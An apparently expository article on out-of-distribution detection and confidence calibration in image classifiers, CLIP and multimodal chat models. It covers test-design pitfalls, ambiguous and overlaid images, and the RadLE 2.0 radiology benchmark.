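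The new photographs are probably harder than most unfamiliar images, because the people who built ImageNet had already accepted each one as belonging to a listed class. But they also remove a shortcut, since photographs from another collection may differ in style, and a detector can use that difference without recognizing that the object is new.

A false positive rate of 64.4% would make such a detector hard to use. If 100 of 10,000 pictures were unfamiliar, the detector would reject about 36 of them along with 495 familiar pictures, so only about 7% of its rejections would be correct.

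### Are the methods tuned to the outliers they are tested on?

The most serious objection to the better results is that the test images may not be as unfamiliar as they seem. A large set of random images used for outlier exposure could include camels, which are a class in CIFAR-100. If so, a CIFAR-10 network tested on CIFAR-100 would already have learned to give camels low confidence. Researchers remove outliers that overlap with the classifier's own classes, but that doesn't remove overlap with the test images. In Rashid and colleagues' experiment on extreme noise, outlier exposure worked well on valid images but failed completely on the scaled ones, which shows how little the training can carry over.

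The opposite mistake can also distort a test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes tests that treat one of the classifier's own training classes as unfamiliar. If the researchers don't remove that class before training, the detector has already learned from it, and its score may reflect this error more than the quality of the method.

Detection methods that never train on unfamiliar images can still depend on them if their settings are tuned on such images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 21 detection methods on eight sets of unfamiliar images. They tuned any adjustable settings on a separate set that included unfamiliar images. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but a real user may not have suitable examples of the unfamiliar images the classifier will be given.

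Krumpl and colleagues also found that many detection methods work best on networks trained in the standard way. They tested 56 versions of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different procedures, and no method was best for every version. Average detection improved with accuracy up to the original network's 76.2%, then declined slightly as accuracy rose further. Training methods such as mixup and CutMix narrowed the range of the largest logits, so those for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. Scores based on the geometry of the features were more stable.

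Some researchers avoid using unfamiliar images to choose a method's settings. Rashid and colleagues chose PreLoad's settings by its accuracy on familiar images, although they still trained it on outliers. Mukhoti and colleagues fitted the density and chose its threshold using only the training set. Neither precaution prevents researchers from favouring designs that do well on popular tests. Testing on new collections such as Fi-ImageNet-1k can reveal this problem, but the higher error rates there could also come from harder photographs. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a new collection that is as difficult as the old one.

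## Confidence in models that combine images and language

An ordinary classifier's list of classes is fixed before training. CLIP, the network that interprets prompts for diffusion models, can also classify pictures using any list of names the user types in. Multimodal chat models answer questions about a picture in free text, so they can name two objects, describe an overlay or decline to answer. Both kinds of model avoid some limits of a fixed list, but their confidence also depends on how the user words the names or the question.

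### Classifying with written names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers. It learns from pictures with captions, and training moves a picture's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a cat". The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, give the formula for turning the similarities s into probabilities:

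probability of name k = e^(τ × s_k) ÷ (sum of e^(τ × s_j) over all names j)

Multiplying by τ is the same as dividing by a temperature of 1/τ. CLIP learns a τ of about 100 during training, so a difference of 0.02 in similarity becomes a margin of 2.

Suppose a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.27 with "cat", 0.25 with "dog" and 0.20 with "truck". The confidence in "cat" then depends on the rest of the list:

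| Names on the list | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|
| Cat, truck | 0.999 |
| Cat, dog, truck | 0.88 |
| Cat, dog, truck and 997 other names with a similarity of 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Cat, dog, truck and "kitten", with a similarity of 0.27 | 0.47 |

Every row uses the same picture and the same network. Confidence drops in the last row because two names fit the same animal, so the drop does not indicate uncertainty about the picture.

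Names with similar vectors also limit the margin. Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, show that if the vectors of two names are separated by an angle θ, the margin between them is at most

2 × τ × sin(θ ÷ 2)

With τ at 100 and an angle of 1 degree, the margin cannot exceed 1.7, so confidence cannot exceed 0.85 for any picture. At 25 degrees the limit on the margin is 43, which allows near-certainty. The bound therefore matters mainly for names that are almost synonyms. It also prevents CLIP's margins from growing forever as a picture is brightened, which can happen in Hein and colleagues' theorem. However, the limit is usually too high to prevent overconfidence.

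### Adding "none of these"

Adding the phrase "none of these" to CLIP's list of names does not reliably catch unlisted objects, because CLIP turns the phrase into a vector without taking the other names into account. If a user later adds "bicycle" to the list, "none of these" becomes false for a photograph of a bicycle, but the phrase's similarity to the photograph stays the same.

Suppose CLIP compares an image of a bicycle with the labels "cat", "dog" and "truck", and the similarities are 0.17, 0.18 and 0.21. CLIP labels the image "truck" with a confidence of 0.94. Adding the label "none of these", with a similarity of 0.19, lowers that confidence only to 0.83. CLIP would choose "none of these" only if its similarity were above 0.21, and nothing in CLIP's training ensures that it will be.

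*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of such classifiers and object detectors on objects missing from the list of names they were given. The models often gave these objects one of the listed names. Adding more and more names made the models worse both at recognizing listed objects and at handling unlisted ones. One likely reason is that each new name is another chance for a wrong match. Miller and colleagues also tried scores based on the model's uncertainty and vectors dedicated to representing "something else". They consider the vectors promising.

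### Calibration on familiar and new classes

CLIP is often fairly well calibrated before anyone adapts it to a task, and adaptation can undo this. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) measured the effect of test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model while it is in use, without labels. The table gives averages over four variants of ImageNet that differ from its ordinary photographs. TPT and TPS are two adaptation methods, and the last column is for a new correction that moves the entropy of the output back towards its original level:

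| Method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with the new correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 57.2% | 0.050 | not reported | not reported |
| TPT | 59.8% | 0.121 | 0.067 | 0.056 |
| TPS | 63.2% | 0.285 | 0.141 | 0.082 |

TPS improved accuracy by 6 percentage points but made the calibration error almost six times as large. Even after the best correction, the calibration error was still higher than that of unadapted CLIP.

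Another way to adapt CLIP is prompt tuning, which replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from a few labelled photographs, often 16 per class. Users can apply the same vectors to the names of classes that were not part of the tuning. These classes are unfamiliar only in that sense, since their names are on the list CLIP chooses from at test time. Each picture therefore has a correct answer, and calibration can be measured as usual.

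Sharifdeen and colleagues found that tuned models tend to be underconfident on the classes they were tuned on and overconfident on new ones. For new classes, the average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.044 to 0.125 after tuning with CoOp. Temperature scaling, which applies a single temperature to all classes and so cannot correct both problems, reduced it only to 0.095.

*Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) therefore proposed a temperature that depends on the predicted class. The method measures how much tuning has changed the distance between a new name's vector and those of the familiar names, and adjusts the confidence accordingly. It needs no pictures of the new classes. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the ECE to 0.070, still well above the original 0.044.

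Ahamed and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to this movement of the text vectors. If tuning turns a name's vector by 5 degrees, its logit can change by up to 8.7. Their method adds two penalties during tuning, one for names whose vectors are too close together and one for vectors that move too far from their original direction. It lowered the average calibration error on new classes across 15 image collections. Their explanation for familiar classes has less support, because the expected link between angles and calibration error was weak when they compared collections.

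### Three measures of confidence in a chat model

A chat model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a softmax gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A model shown the duck-rabbit might give 0.5 to "bird", 0.3 to "du" (the start of "duck") and 0.2 to "rabb". The largest token probability is then 0.5, but the duck reading has 0.8 in total, because "bird" and "du" both express it.

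One can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If the model picks tokens at random according to these probabilities, about 32 of 40 answers should favour the duck. This method counts different wordings of the same answer together, and it works even when a company doesn't reveal token probabilities.

Finally, the user can ask the model how sure it is. The model generates this stated confidence as text, just as it generates the answer, so the figure need not match how often the model repeats that answer. It may write "95%" after an answer that it gives in only 80% of attempts. None of the three measures is automatically calibrated. Repeated answers, for example, can agree because the model makes the same mistake every time.

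Unlike an ordinary classifier, a model that answers questions about images can be uncertain because of the question as well as the image. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) uses photographs and questions from blind people, with ten human answers to each question. It separates disagreements caused by a poor picture, a vague question or a mismatch between the two.

### Pictures with two meanings

*Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) collected 40 answers for each of 83 double-meaning images from LLaVA-1.6, a model that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model. With neutral questions such as "What is in this image?", the answers clearly favoured one reading for 38 images. For each of ten others, at least 95% of the answers gave neither. For a Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see from above or from below, all 40 answers described a cube without specifying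 a viewpoint.

When Agate instead asked a question with two options, the model chose one for each of the ten images. Its answers split almost evenly for three Necker cubes and at least 70/30 for the other seven images. So agreement can fall from 100% to about 50% on the same picture when only the question changes. The neutral answer, "a drawing of a cube", is true of both readings.

Agate also looked for signs of both readings inside CLIP. In 50 of 69 images, features for both readings were active at once, which suggests that the choice between them happens later, in the language model. However, the threshold for counting a reading's features as active was their median activity in pictures showing only the other reading, so about half of those unambiguous pictures would pass it too. The result is more convincing for the duck-rabbits, all 12 of which passed both thresholds.

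In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models name both animals in an ambiguous image when asked to list every animal in it. They showed five LLaVA models the classic duck-rabbit and 50 generated images that change from one animal to the other when rotated. As controls, they used pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side.

At the angle where duck and rabbit were equally likely, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave only about 10% of the probability to answers naming several animals. It gave such answers at least 98% for the side-by-side pictures, so it was able to list two animals. A typical answer at the duck-rabbit angle named one animal without mentioning any doubt, even though the token probabilities were evenly split between the two.

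The models' object counts may explain this. All five models gave "1" a probability of at least 0.88 for the ambiguous pictures and "2" a probability of at least 0.87 for the controls. On a drawing whose figure and background form a raven and a bear, three models were less sure that there was only one object, and they gave 43% to 51% of their probability to answers that named both animals. The other two counted one object and named only one animal.

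Hints also shifted the answers. Adding "It starts with 'r'" made "rabbit" a more likely answer for the duck-rabbit but had almost no effect on a picture of only a duck. Takatsuki and colleagues compared these patterns with published findings on people, who also usually report one reading at a time and respond to rotation and context. They did not collect human answers to their generated images, so the comparison is only qualitative.

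Naming one animal may be a fair answer to "What is this?", but some tests require more. BLNL's *AmbiBench* includes questions and reference answers for ambiguous images, and the reference answer for a double-meaning picture can be "duck; rabbit". A model that confidently answers "duck" would then be only half right. According to Agate, the AmbiBench researchers raised one small model's accuracy from 29% to 42% by strengthening the parts of the network involved in switching between readings.

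### Two texts in the same place

Overlaid texts are closer to a blend, because both are present and people can read both. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images in which one text has thin, sharp outlines and another consists of soft shading in the same place. Ten people and six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families transcribed them at two sizes. The table gives the share of texts transcribed without error:

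| Reader | Outlined text, 512 pixels wide | Shaded text, 512 pixels wide | Outlined text, 64 pixels wide | Shaded text, 64 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models | 80.3% to 99.7% | 0% to 1% | 0% | 93.7% to 100% |

People read both the outlined and the shaded text correctly in 96% of the large images. The models almost never read the shaded text at that size, even when the instructions explained that there were two texts and how to separate them. They could read it once shrinking the image had removed the competing thin outlines.

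The detailed instructions made some models give two answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash returned an average of 1.87 texts per image instead of 1.02, but got the shaded text right in only 0.7% of images. Most of the second texts were unrelated to the real one. A chat model that names two things in an overlay may therefore not have recognized both, particularly if the user told it to expect two.

İncidelen and colleagues used a single style of lettering and did not measure confidence. Their participants had unlimited time and could change their viewing distance, unlike those who saw blended photographs for 100 milliseconds. They tested six models, but not stronger ones such as Claude Fable 5.

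Earlier results with hidden pictures were similar. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, used a diffusion model to hide words and objects in 112 ordinary-looking scenes. When asked directly, none of the 11 models recognized more than 5.36% of the hidden words or of the hidden objects. Asking whether a particular word or object was there raised the best result only to 10.71%. After Li and colleagues shrank the images to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model recognized more than 90%.

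People make a similar adjustment without being told to. *SMSP* (2026) reports that, with no time limit, ten participants identified nearly all of another set of hidden characters, and that all of them squinted or moved back from the screen.

Shrinking does not work equally well for every model. *Now You See the Hate* (2026) tested a much smaller model on Li and colleagues' images and found that the model's accuracy fell from 17.0% to 2.7% when the images were shrunk. Accuracy reached 98.2% when the model answered questions about several altered versions of each image. That figure is generous because a correct answer on any version counted as a success, as *ControlTrace* (2026) notes. *ControlTrace* also repeated the shrinking test with a different model on 84 of the images and found a smaller improvement than Li and colleagues had.

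### Difficult diagnoses in RadLE 2.0

Unlike these tests, RadLE 2.0, a radiology test released in July 2026, had models report how sure they were. It consists of difficult diagnoses rather than blends or drawings with two meanings, so it shows how models handle hard real images that have a correct answer.

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India developed a 200-case test and used it to compare 16 models with a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Each model had to give a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4, or answer "I don't know". A correct answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

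The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. These scores are not accuracy rates. If each case is worth up to 10 points, someone could score about 989 either by answering every case with full confidence and getting 75% right, or by answering only half the cases, all correctly, and declining the rest.

The rule rewards declining when an answer is more likely to be wrong than right, but it may not reward reporting confidence accurately. A model with a 60% chance of being right gains an average of 2 points by reporting full confidence (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If a middle rating gained or lost 5 points, the average gain would be only 1. The best strategy would then be to report full confidence whenever the chance of being right exceeded 50%, so a high score would not prove good calibration.

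The models' ranking also depended on the measure. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, close to that of the radiologists, while Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at passing cases to a person when it should. According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

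Accuracy had improved quickly since the first version of the test, which had 50 cases. In September 2025 the best model got 30% right, compared with 83% for radiologists. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, against 45% for trainees. Three further runs used a different interface and more reasoning, and scored 59%, 52% and 60%. These totals were fairly similar, but they don't show whether the model gave each patient the same diagnosis every time.

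Both versions contain cases chosen for their difficulty, which makes overconfidence easier to find than on routine scans. People can be overconfident on such cases too. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Tzur Guetta, 2026) describes an Israeli study in which professionals were right about 37% of the time on hard X-rays but remained very confident.
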